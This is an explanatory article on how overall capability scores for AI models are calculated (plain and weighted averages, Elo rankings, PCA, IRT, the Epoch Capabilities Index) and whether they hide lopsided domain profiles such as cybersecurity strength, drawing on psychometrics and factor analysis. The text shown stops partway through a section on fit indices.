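# Whether general capability factors in AI benchmarks conceal domain-specific strengths and risks

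## What a single capability score says about a model

A general capability factor is a variable that statisticians infer from correlations among the scores of many AI models on many tests. Psychologists have studied the human counterpart, the general factor behind IQ scores, for more than a century, and much of the vocabulary comes from them. A model that does well in mathematics usually does well in programming and science too, so many evaluators combine results into one number and rank models by it. But two models with the same number may differ widely in one field. If that field is computer hacking, the difference may be what a developer or regulator most needs to know.

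### Benchmarks, scores and profiles

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators use to compare AI models. The score is usually the percentage of correct answers. GSM8K, for example, consists of school arithmetic word problems. In one, the model has to work out how much each boy receives if the boys in a group of 180 children share $3,900, given the ratio of boys to girls. HellaSwag provides the start of an everyday scene and four possible continuations, and the model has to pick the most plausible. An evaluation suite is a collection of benchmarks that evaluators run on the same models.

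An overall score is a single number that summarises a model's results on a whole suite of benchmarks. It can be a plain average or something more elaborate, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, for which the research organisation Epoch AI fits several dozen benchmarks to one scale. A domain is a field of tasks that evaluators treat as one group, such as mathematics or cybersecurity. A domain score summarises a model's results on the benchmarks in one domain, and a model's capability profile is the set of its domain scores.

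Take two invented models, A and B, with scores out of 100 in four domains.

| | Mathematics | Science | Coding | Cybersecurity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 80 | 60 | 30 | 65 |
| Model B | 70 | 65 | 65 | 60 | 65 |

A leads by 20 points in mathematics and 15 in science, while B leads by 5 in coding and 30 in cybersecurity. These leads cancel out, so a reader who sees only the average will think the models are equally capable, although B scores twice as high as A in cybersecurity. The tie also depends on which benchmarks the suite includes and how it weights them. Without cybersecurity, A averages about 77 and B about 67. If cybersecurity counts double, A falls to 58 and B to 64. Each average correctly measures performance on a different mixture of tasks that someone chose.

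A profile also needs careful reading, because which test-taker looks lopsided can depend on how the tester groups the items. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar pair of test-takers, which both average 0.625 on six tasks. The first scores something on every task, while the second fails two completely, so the first looks like the generalist. But each task contains four items, and regrouping them by subject and difficulty makes the second look more general. The first gets every item in one subject wrong, while the second is reliably good at easy items and does worse on hard ones.

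The same caution applies to the table above. A scored lower in cybersecurity (30) than in coding (60), but that might only be because the cybersecurity tasks were harder. Comparing A with B within one column is safer, because both models attempted the same tasks.

### Correlation and share of variance

Comparing two models cannot show whether contrasts like this are common. That requires scores from many models and a measure of how closely the scores on two benchmarks move together. The usual measure is the correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1. It is 1 when the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, so that knowing one score gives the other. It is 0 when the scores have no straight-line trend, and −1 when they lie exactly on a falling line, so that models that do better on one benchmark do worse on the other.

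The square of the correlation between two scores is the share of variance in one that the other accounts for. Variance is the average squared distance of scores from their mean. If the overall score correlates at 0.9 with the cybersecurity score across a hundred models, differences in the overall score account for 81% of the variance in cybersecurity scores (0.9 squared is 0.81). The other 19% is variance in the residuals. A residual here is a model's actual cybersecurity score minus the score predicted from its overall score, which stands in for the general factor.

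The 19 per cent of variance left unexplained is often large enough to matter. Variance is in squared units, so the standard deviation of the residuals is the square root of 0.19, or about 0.44, times that of the scores. If cybersecurity scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the residuals have one of nearly 9. With a bell-shaped spread, about a third of the models would then score more than 9 points above or below their predicted cybersecurity score. At a correlation of 0.8, which most people would still call strong, the residuals' standard deviation is 12 points.

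### Spearman's general factor

The idea that one variable lies behind many test results goes back to the English psychologist Charles Spearman. Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, compared boys at a preparatory school on four school subjects, on musical talent and on pitch discrimination, the ability to tell two nearly identical tones apart. These are the correlations he observed:

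| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive. Psychologists call this pattern, in which every pair of tests in a suite is positively correlated, a positive manifold. Surprisingly, the smallest correlation is between pitch and music, the two tests one might expect to be most closely related. Musical talent correlated more strongly with mathematics and languages than with pitch.

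Spearman wanted to know whether the thing that school subjects have in common is the same as the thing that the two tests of hearing have in common. The school subjects correlated with one another at 0.71 on average, the hearing tests with each other at 0.40, and the two groups across the divide at 0.56. He divided the last figure by the square root of the product of the first two:

0.56 / √(0.71 × 0.40)

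If both groups reflect a single common element, the result should be about 1. His first method gave slightly more than 1, a second gave 0.96, and he took the average as 1.00. From this and similar calculations he inferred that dissimilar intellectual activities correlate because they all draw, to varying degrees, on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". The words in brackets allow for more than one common function, a possibility that later summaries of his theory usually play down.

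Spearman drew this bold conclusion from little data. The experiment included 33 boys from the school, and his main correlation used 22 of them. His results also contained an exception. When he compared two Latin exercises with two French ones, the same calculation gave only 0.86. Squaring that gives 74%, so the French exercises lacked about a quarter of what the Latin exercises had in common. Closely related tests therefore shared something beyond the general factor.

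Statisticians now use factor analysis, which estimates such common variables from all the correlations at once. A test's loading on a factor measures how strongly the test reflects that factor. Spearman's equivalent figures were 0.86 for mathematics, 0.70 for music and 0.44 for judging weights. Squaring them gives the share of the variation in each test's scores that the factor accounts for, which is 74%, 49% and 19%. So a suite can have a strong general factor and still include a test that the factor hardly predicts. Spearman also knew that a correlation allows individual exceptions. He wrote that it expresses "a limited and precisely measured tendency", and the best musician in the school was far from its best scholar.

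AI models show the same pattern more strongly. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analyzed 591 models' scores on twelve tests. Every correlation between tests was positive, and the mean was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in typical human samples. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variance (the mean of the squared loadings), compared with the usual 40 to 50% in people. The tests may explain part of the gap. Many had hundreds of questions, which makes scores more reliable and correlations higher, and none measured spatial ability, so the set was narrower than a good human battery.

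### A description of differences among models

A general factor describes differences among the models tested, so it does not show that each model contains a single component of intelligence that is larger in some models than in others. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues accordingly call the general factor in human intelligence a feature of the population sample, which does not measure how general any one individual is.

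Of models A and B, the one that scores higher in mathematics scores lower in cybersecurity, so the correlation between the two subjects is −1. With only two models, it could only be 1 or −1. Adding an old model that scores 20 in everything and a new one that scores 95 in everything raises the correlation to about 0.64, even though A and B haven't changed. Conversely, if every model in a sample had the same abilities, no general factor could appear, however capable the models were, because there would be no differences for it to describe.

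Psychologists have debated the same question about people's test scores. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, consider the claim that Einstein would have done worse on an IQ test if he had been less intelligent. On their analysis, the claim means only that the score would have been lower if the tester had drawn a less intelligent person, although it seems to describe a cause in Einstein's head. A model of differences between people doesn't explain how any one of them produces an answer, and a thousand successful replications would not change that. Borsboom and Dolan (2006), in *Why g Is Not an Adaptation*, made a related objection to an evolutionary theory that treated the general factor, *g*, as a mechanism common to the whole species. They argued that the evidence for *g* concerns individual differences.

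There is some direct evidence that abilities can correlate across individuals without rising and falling together within each individual. *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures of cognitive abilities* tracked healthy younger adults from day to day and found the general factor less prominent within persons than between them. A good day on one task did not reliably mean a good day on the others. The finding does not apply directly to AI systems, because people's daily fluctuations are a poor model of how a system changes in training. It does show why a correlation across models is weak grounds for expecting one model's cybersecurity score to rise when its developer improves its mathematics, and why an experiment is needed to find out whether it does.

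None of this rules out a common cause. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, separates psychometric *g*, the statistical regularity, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that would explain it. *A dynamical model of general intelligence* (2006) shows that the first can exist without the second, because a positive manifold can emerge when separate mental processes help one another develop. Krakauer adds that AI models are an odd population to sample because developers build each one to improve on its predecessors. Early models therefore tend to be bad at everything and late ones good at everything, like the two extra models in the example above.

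### Three questions that people run together

Disputes about overall scores often mix up three questions, and an answer to one of them does not settle the others.

One is whether a general factor exists at all, in the statistical sense. *AI Cartography* (2026) sets out the two extreme positions. At one extreme, each benchmark measures its own ability and the abilities are unrelated, so that correlations between benchmarks should be zero. At the other, a single ability accounts for everything that the scores have in common. In symbols, a model's score on an item is

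*y* = *λg* + *ε*

where *g* is the model's position on the general factor, *λ* is the item's loading, and *ε* is a remainder peculiar to that item. A positive manifold is fatal to the first position. It does not prove the second, because several related abilities would also produce positive correlations everywhere.

Some variance always remains after the general factor is removed, if only because of chance in which questions a benchmark includes. This remainder may be unrelated noise, or it may form a pattern. If models that do better than expected on one cybersecurity benchmark also tend to do better than expected on a second, the residuals carry information about cybersecurity that the general factor leaves out. Spearman's Latin and French exercises showed a pattern of this sort. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a general factor accounted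 for 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks, but that share alone does not show whether the other quarter is noise or has a pattern.

Whether the remainder matters depends on the decision as much as on the data. Suppose a developer restricts access to any model that scores above 50 in cybersecurity. The rule covers B but not A, even though their averages are identical. Even a much smaller gap can change the outcome if it puts one model above the threshold. A company that wants help with ordinary office work might reasonably ignore the same 30-point gap, however well established, because it will never use the model for cybersecurity.

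Correlations across a large and varied set of AI models can establish a general factor. To find out whether the scores have structure beyond that factor, statisticians compare one-factor statistical models with multi-factor ones and examine the residuals. To find out whether the remaining structure matters, researchers need to test whether domain scores predict some outcome better than the overall score does, and to evaluate individual AI models closely in the domain at stake. These methods can give conflicting results, as structural and predictive tests did in *One Capability or Many?* (2026) on economic benchmarks for the most advanced AI models.

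## How one score is calculated from many benchmarks

Models A and B tie at 65 because each overall score in the example is a plain average of four domain scores. Evaluators also use weighted averages, rankings from pairwise wins, the first principal component and item response theory. Each method reduces a model's profile to one number and loses different information.

### Weighted averages

To calculate a weighted average, an evaluator multiplies each domain score by a weight and adds up the results. The weights sum to 1. The earlier example counts cybersecurity double, so it gets a weight of 0.4 and the other three domains get 0.2 each. With these weights, B leads by 64 to 58.

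If cybersecurity has weight *w* and the other three domains share the rest equally, A's lead over B is 10 − 40*w* points. A leads when *w* is below 0.25 and trails when it is above. Someone has to choose *w* by judging how much cybersecurity matters, because the scores don't determine it.

One prominent index of this kind comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Version 5.0.1 combines nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

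| Category | Evaluation | Tasks | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Business projects spanning several weeks | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across several office applications | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode | Changes to open-source software | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench | Tasks in a computer terminal | 10% |
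| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific tasks in a terminal | 15% |
| | CritPt (hard subset) | Problems with numerical or symbolic answers | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | 3,000 open questions | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | 1,000 questions on reasoning and knowledge | 10% |

AA-Omniscience contributes two numbers, 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding made-up answers. None of the four categories is cybersecurity.

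The total hides a good deal of variation. Raschka (2026), in *AA Intelligence Index*, lists Mistral Large 4 with a total of 26.0. Its category scores are 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general questions. Giving knowledge work a weight of 0.4 and the others 0.2 would raise the total to about 29, and doing the same for science would lower it to about 23. (As with model A, the lower scores may only reflect harder tasks.)

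Artificial Analysis has changed its weights. In version 4.3, from September 2026, it gave agents and general questions 30% each, and coding and scientific reasoning 20% each. A model's total can therefore change between versions even if the model stays the same, which is why Raschka records the version and date of every score. The company also publishes indexes for single professions. According to its *Capability Indexes Methodology*, the weights in these indexes depend on how often each capability comes up in real work in the field. This makes sense for someone buying an AI model but is less useful to a regulator, because a dangerous capability can matter a great deal even if people rarely use it.

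### Rankings from pairwise wins

Some evaluators don't score answers at all. On LMArena, a public website, people see answers from two AI models to the same prompt and vote for the better one. The site then needs to turn a large pile of votes into one ranking, and the standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model. It assigns every AI model a strength *s* and assumes that

P(*i* beats *j*) = σ(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ)

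where σ is the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal strengths give a probability of 50%. A lead of one unit gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. A computer searches for the strengths that make the recorded wins and losses most probable. Evaluators usually stretch the result to the scale of chess ratings (Elo), on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

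Suppose model P beats model Q in three out of four votes, and Q beats model R equally often. Each result means odds of 3 to 1, or a gap of about 191 Elo points. The formula then implies that P beats R with odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. A ranking can therefore cover many models without a vote on every pair.

The same assumption fails when models are good at different things. Suppose P beats Q, Q beats R and R beats P, each with 60% of the votes, and every pair receives the same number of votes. All three models then get the same fitted score and tie in the ranking, even though no two of them are evenly matched.

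Counting pairwise wins also ignores the size of each win. If each domain counts as one contest, A and B tie 2–2, with A winning mathematics and science and B winning coding and cybersecurity. B's 30-point lead in cybersecurity counts no more than its 5-point lead in coding. If A had scored slightly higher in coding, it would have won 3–1, however badly it did in cybersecurity. On a voting site, the prompts people enter determine how much each domain counts, so a ranking built mostly on everyday questions contains little information about cybersecurity.

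An Elo score also measures a model only relative to its opponents. The essay *General capability* points out that the gap between two Elo scores gives the chance that one model beats the other, but does not measure anything beyond that. So two models can have very different scores and both be useless for a hard task.

An average can also include pairwise ratings. For AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis combines checks against a marking scheme with comparisons in which AI judges choose the better of two submissions. It fits the ratings with a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for unreliable judges, then subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A lead of 200 Elo points thus becomes 0.1, or 1.5 points on the whole index at a weight of 15%. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double the lead to 3 points, so the choice of divisor affects the benchmark's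 influence on the index, just as its weight does.

### The first principal component

A benchmark's influence on an average depends on how widely its scores are spread, as well as on its stated weight. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), a government body that tests AI models, compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with three American models. The four models' scores ranged from 90% to 100% on one mathematics benchmark and from 32% to 71% on a set of hacking challenges. With equal weights, moving from the lowest score to the highest on the hacking challenges would raise a model's average about four times as much as doing so on the mathematics benchmark.

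Principal component analysis (PCA) usually begins by removing this difference. The analyst subtracts each benchmark's mean from its scores and divides by their standard deviation, so that every benchmark has the same spread. A computer then finds the weights that give the weighted sum the greatest possible variance across models, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. That sum is the first principal component, and each model's value on it serves as its overall score. (The later components help statisticians test how many abilities a suite measures.)

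These weights come from the correlations between scores rather than being chosen by hand, so a domain can get little weight because its scores vary independently of the others. Suppose mathematics and science scores correlate at 0.8 with each other, but cybersecurity scores correlate at only 0.2 with either. The weights are then 0.67 for mathematics, 0.67 for science and 0.30 for cybersecurity. The resulting overall score accounts for 86% of the variance in mathematics and in science scores, but only 17% of the variance in cybersecurity scores.

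The weights also depend on which benchmarks and AI models the evaluator includes. Adding a second mathematics benchmark that correlates strongly with the first makes the component reflect mathematics more. Adding new AI models changes the correlations and can change old models' scores.

Ordinary PCA also needs a full table, with every model tested on every benchmark. Published results fall far short of this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, an attempt by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) to put many benchmarks on one scale, covers 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks but has only 1,324 scores, about 19% of the possible total. To get a full table, an analyst has to drop most of the models and benchmarks or fill the gaps with guesses.

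### CAISI's item response model

Item response theory (IRT) copes with gaps because it estimates the difficulty of the tasks along with the ability of the test-takers. Educational testers developed it to compare students who had sat different exams. CAISI uses the simplest version, the one-parameter model:

*p* = σ(*θ* − *δ*)

Here *θ* is the AI model's capability, *δ* is the difficulty of a task, and *p* is the probability that the model solves it. When capability equals difficulty, *p* is 50%. The formula is almost the same as Bradley–Terry, with tasks in place of opponents.

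For its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI fitted this formula to results from 35 AI models on 16 benchmarks. It gave equal weight to each of five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain. A domain with three benchmarks therefore counts as much as a domain with one. CAISI ran only some of the hacking challenges on DeepSeek V4 Pro, so it used the fitted model to estimate a score of 32% for the full set.

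CAISI reports capability on a scale like that of chess ratings. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a rise of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. To convert any other gap, divide it by 400 and raise 10 to that power. An invented gap of 300 points gives 10^0.75, or about 5.6 times the odds. What that means in percentages depends on the task:

| Weaker model's chance of solving the task | Stronger model's chance, 300 points ahead |
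|---|---|
| 10% | 38% |
| 50% | 85% |
| 90% | 98% |

In the DeepSeek evaluation, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. The formula applies this ratio to every task, whether it involves geometry or hacking, so it cannot represent a lead that is wide in one domain and narrow in another.

The one-parameter version of item response theory would not separate A from B. A standard fit chooses the *θ* at which the weighted number of tasks the formula predicts the model will solve equals the weighted number it did solve. If A and B attempt the same tasks and solve the same weighted number, they therefore get the same *θ*, even if A's successes are mostly in mathematics and B solves twice as many cybersecurity tasks as A. The choice of equal domain weights matters as much here as in a plain average.

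CAISI publishes scores for each benchmark alongside the overall figure, and for GLM-5.2 it also fitted a separate model to cyber results. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, on the overall figure, but in cyber it matched Opus 4.6, which was released two months later.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a similar formula for a much more varied collection of results. It grew out of the work by Ho and colleagues, which Google DeepMind funded and some of its researchers co-wrote. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index itself as Epoch's independent product and gives the number of benchmarks as 41. The formula is:

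predicted score = σ(α_b[C_m − D_b])

The subscript *m* stands for an AI model and *b* for a benchmark. C_m is the model's capability, which Epoch publishes as its ECI. D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope α_b controls how quickly scores rise as capability passes that point.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, the expected score rises from 39% to 59% as a model's capability goes from 140 to 150. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, it rises from 25% to 72%. ARC-AGI therefore separates models whose capability is close to that difficulty more sharply than WeirdML, which separates models over a wider range.

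The ECI uses one score per benchmark, whereas CAISI works with individual tasks. This lets Epoch include benchmarks without published question-by-question results. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that it also means splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding any questions.

The formula depends only on the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction. Doubling them all and halving the slopes also leaves the predictions unchanged. Epoch therefore has to fix two points on the scale. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which determines every other model's score. A score of 150 does not mean 15% more capability than 130, just as 30 °C is not twice as hot as 15 °C.

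Epoch claims that equal gaps in ECI scores are comparable, so going from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. *General capability* disputes this and compares the ECI with IQ, where the size of each interval also comes from modelling assumptions. The objection is fair because the equal spacing follows from the choice of a logistic curve, and another curve that fitted the same scores about as well could space the models differently.

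**Missing scores.** The fit uses only the scores that exist. Suppose an old model has scores on an easy benchmark and a medium one, and a new model has scores on the medium one and a hard one. The shared medium benchmark is enough to place both models and all three benchmarks on one scale. Epoch leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 0.1 and 0.9, because scores near the floor or ceiling are weak evidence of where a model belongs on the scale. If a model qualifies, Epoch keeps all its scores, including those outside that range.

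Missing scores still cause problems when they aren't missing at random. Developers may publish only their best results, and Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that relying on those alone could bias the index. Epoch tries to reduce this problem by running some benchmarks itself and taking other results from independent leaderboards. A more basic gap is that the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, Epoch had to add 34 of them to calculate a separate cyber score. Judging a model's hacking ability from its general ECI therefore mostly means predicting that ability from its performance on other kinds of work.

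Analysts originally fitted C, D and α by minimizing the squared differences between predicted and observed scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. This method, called a frequentist fit, gives a single best value for each capability, and analysts have to estimate the uncertainty separately.

The calculation also gives benchmarks unequal influence. For a given error, a benchmark's influence on a model's estimated capability is proportional to α × *q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the predicted score. If a model's predicted score is 50% on both ARC-AGI and WeirdML, ARC-AGI has about 2.6 times as much influence. At a predicted score of 98%, ARC-AGI has less than a tenth of the influence it has at 50%. The effective weights in the ECI therefore differ between AI models, and nobody sets them directly.

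The current version uses a Bayesian fit. Epoch starts with a wide range of possible values for every capability and difficulty, and the benchmark scores narrow it to a range of plausible ones. The published ECI is the mean of that range, with a 90% interval around it. The fit gives each benchmark its own level of noise and assumes less scatter near 0% and 100% than in the middle. In a November 2026 report on the change, Epoch AI's Alexander Barry says it provides better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. The interval shows how sure Epoch is of a model's place on the one scale, not how uneven the model's abilities are, so a model with many scores could have a narrow interval and a very lopsided profile.

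Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can capture an AI model's capabilities. They assumed one for simplicity, and still found it useful. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, predictions based on this number accounted for an average of 81% of the variance in scores. The number also predicted the length of the tasks, measured in human working time, that AI models could complete in tests by the research organisation METR. It accounted for 85% of the variance in the logarithm of that length, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data.

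Some errors varied by developer, however. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models tended to do better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that developers optimise for different things.

Epoch warns in its FAQ that highly specialised models may receive low ECI scores despite being very capable in their own domain. For example, suppose five benchmarks all have a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.1. A specialist scores 95% on one and 20% on the other four, for an average of 35%. Under the squared-error fit, ignoring the small penalty, its estimated capability is about 139. A generalist that scores 35% on all five gets the same estimate. Using only the specialist's best benchmark would raise its estimate to about 174.

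### Strengths that offset weaknesses

The specialist and the generalist tie because a sum is compensatory, meaning that a high score in one place makes up for a low score elsewhere. Evaluators can choose rules that limit this. The geometric mean multiplies the four domain scores and takes the fourth root. The harmonic mean divides 4 by the sum of their reciprocals, and the minimum keeps only the lowest score. Applied to A and B, they give:

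| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 65 | 60 | 54 | 30 |
| Model B | 65 | 65 | 65 | 60 |

B's overall score barely changes until the last column because its individual scores are close together. A's overall score drops at each step because its cybersecurity score of 30 counts for more each time.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) treats all four as members of one family, the power mean:

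M_p = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p)

Setting *p* to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean. The result approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the lowest score as *p* approaches negative infinity. The paper argues that the arithmetic mean can hide near-zero performance in a key area, which is a serious fault in a measure of general intelligence. It proposes plotting the result for a range of *p*. An even profile gives a flat line, while an uneven one gives a line that falls as *p* decreases. Anyone who needs a single number can average the results over that range.

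These rules also have problems. The paper notes that the minimum changes only when the weakest domain improves, and that the harmonic mean can fall towards zero when the profile is uneven. Both also depend heavily on what counts as zero. Guessing on a multiple-choice test with four options averages 25%, so whether the evaluator subtracts that first can make a large difference. Evaluators must also judge how much weaknesses should matter when they choose *p* or a range for it, much as they judge which domains should matter when they choose weights.

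A similar choice arises within a single benchmark. A hacking task might require a model to find a flaw, which it can do 90% of the time, and to exploit it, which it can do 30% of the time. If the two steps are independent, the model succeeds at both 27% of the time. A compensatory item response model with equal weights instead averages the two abilities on the logistic scale, which gives 66%. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) tried both kinds of formula on data like Epoch's. The version that required all skills did not reach a stable solution, so the final model was compensatory. But the table of scores was only 6% full, so this is weak evidence that AI models can make up for a missing skill.

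The Artificial Analysis index is a weighted sum of benchmark scores, so a strong coding score can make up for a weak one in science. Some of its benchmarks don't allow this kind of offsetting within a task. In AutomationBench, a model that breaks a safety rule gets zero for the task, however much of the work it completed. In FrontierCode, failing one essential check also results in a zero.

A score that penalises weaknesses can understate the risk of misuse. A third model, C, might score 30 in mathematics, 30 in science, 50 in coding and 90 in cybersecurity. Its arithmetic mean of 50, geometric mean of 45 and harmonic mean of 41 are all lower than A's or B's, and its minimum of 30 only ties with A's. Yet C is by far the best of the three at hacking. A rule based on the highest score in any dangerous domain would flag C, while the rules that penalise weaknesses score it even lower than the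 plain average does.

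## How to test how many abilities a set of benchmarks measures

An evaluator can calculate an overall score from any table of results, whether the benchmarks measure one ability or ten. To find out how many they measure, statisticians use tests that psychologists and exam boards developed to analyze people's scores. These tests can disagree even on perfect data from a small invented suite, because some measure how large the general factor is and others check whether the scores have any other structure.

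### The correlation matrix

Suppose many AI models take two mathematics benchmarks and two cybersecurity benchmarks, and their scores correlate as follows:

| | Maths 1 | Maths 2 | Cyber 1 | Cyber 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Maths 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Cyber 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Cyber 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

An analyst starts with a table like this, called a correlation matrix. Every correlation is positive, a pattern known as a positive manifold. But benchmarks from the same domain correlate at 0.8, and benchmarks from different domains at only 0.6. Spearman's 1904 calculation gives 0.6/√(0.8 × 0.8) = 0.75, well below the 1 that a single common ability would produce. The suite therefore measures two closely related abilities.

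An analyst can easily see the pattern in the six correlations between four benchmarks, but needs some way to summarise the 780 correlations between forty.

### Eigenvalues and rules for counting them

Researchers usually summarise a correlation matrix by its eigenvalues, each of which is the variance of one principal component. Each of the four standardised benchmarks has a variance of 1, so the eigenvalues add up to 4.

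| Component | Meaning | Eigenvalue | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All four benchmarks together | 3.0 | 75% |
| 2 | Mathematics minus cybersecurity | 0.6 | 15% |
| 3 | Maths 1 minus Maths 2 | 0.2 | 5% |
| 4 | Cyber 1 minus Cyber 2 | 0.2 | 5% |

Each row of this matrix contains the same four values, so the first eigenvalue is the sum of any row, 1 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 3.0. Counting the cybersecurity entries as negative gives the second, 1 + 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.6. The last two are both 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

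The Kaiser rule keeps only components with eigenvalues above 1, on the grounds that a component with less variance than a single benchmark is not a useful summary. Here it keeps one component, so it misses the second domain. With the correlation within domains still at 0.8, the rule would detect both domains only if the correlation between them were below 0.4.

Parallel analysis replaces the fixed threshold with one that depends on the sample. The analyst generates independent random scores for the same number of models and benchmarks, then calculates the eigenvalues of their correlations. The largest is above 1 by chance alone, especially when there are few models. The analyst repeats this many times and keeps each component of the real data whose eigenvalue is larger than nearly all the random ones in the same position. This prevents noise from being counted as an ability, but it still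 misses the second domain, because the second random eigenvalue for four benchmarks is around 1, well above 0.6.

Some analysts look for a point where the eigenvalues level off, or require the components to account for a set share of the variance. Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, describe a basic skills exam with six subscores. Its largest eigenvalue was 4.3 (72% of the total) and the other five were below 0.5, so they judged the exam essentially one-dimensional. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, chose the number of factors for a suite of 44 AI benchmarks by combining the Kaiser rule with a threshold of 85% of the variance. In the invented suite, the first component accounts for 75% of the variance and the first two for 90%, so two components are needed to reach the threshold, but only one meets the Kaiser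 rule.

### Principal components and factors

Principal component analysis summarises all the variance in the scores, including variance specific to a single benchmark, while factor analysis separates that specific variance from the variance benchmarks share. A benchmark's communality is the share of its variance that the common factors account for, and its uniqueness is the rest. Maimon and colleagues preferred factor analysis because a single odd benchmark with a large variance can dominate a principal component.

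A one-factor model fitted to the invented suite by least squares has a loading of 0.82 on every benchmark. Under this model, every pair would correlate at 0.82 squared, or 0.67, which is the average of the two correlations of 0.8 and the four of 0.6. The factor accounts for 67% of the variance. The first component accounts for 75% because it also includes some of the variance unique to individual benchmarks.

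Two factors reproduce all six correlations exactly. Each benchmark then has a communality of 0.8 and a uniqueness of 0.2. Replacing the 1s on the diagonal of the correlation matrix with 0.8 removes the uniqueness and changes the eigenvalues to 2.8, 0.4, 0 and 0. Two of these are above zero, so the benchmarks share two dimensions. Parallel analysis on this reduced matrix compares 0.4 with eigenvalues from random data, which are close to zero, and would detect the second factor if enough models were tested.

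### Exploratory and confirmatory factor analysis

In exploratory factor analysis, any benchmark may load on any factor, and the data determine the loadings. But they don't determine them completely. These three descriptions of the suite fit its correlations equally well:

| Description | Loadings of each maths benchmark | Loadings of each cyber benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| A general factor and a contrast | 0.84 and 0.32 | 0.84 and −0.32 |
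| Two uncorrelated factors | 0.82 and 0.37 | 0.37 and 0.82 |
| Two factors that correlate at 0.75 | 0.89 and 0 | 0 and 0.89 |

In the first row, the squared loadings are 0.7 and 0.1. Two maths benchmarks therefore correlate at 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8, and a maths benchmark correlates with a cyber benchmark at 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. Statisticians move between such descriptions by rotating the factors, and usually choose the rotation that is easiest to interpret. So an exploratory analysis can establish that the suite has two dimensions, but not that one of them is general ability. The name of a factor is also the analyst's interpretation. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) argues that the dominant factor in AI benchmark scores is often just a proxy for model size.

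In confirmatory factor analysis, the analyst decides in advance which benchmarks reflect which factors and sets the other loadings to zero. The analyst then estimates the remaining loadings and compares the correlations they imply with the observed ones. The standard measure of the mismatch is a chi-square statistic, χ² = (*N* − 1)*F*, where *N* is the number of AI models and *F* is zero for a perfect match. Its degrees of freedom, *df*, are the number of correlations minus the number of values estimated.

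Chi-square grows with the number of models, so a large sample can condemn a trivial mismatch. Analysts therefore also report two indices that correct for this:

RMSEA = √[(χ² − *df*) / (*df* × (*N* − 1))]

CFI = 1 − (χ² − *df*) / (χ²₀ − *df*₀)

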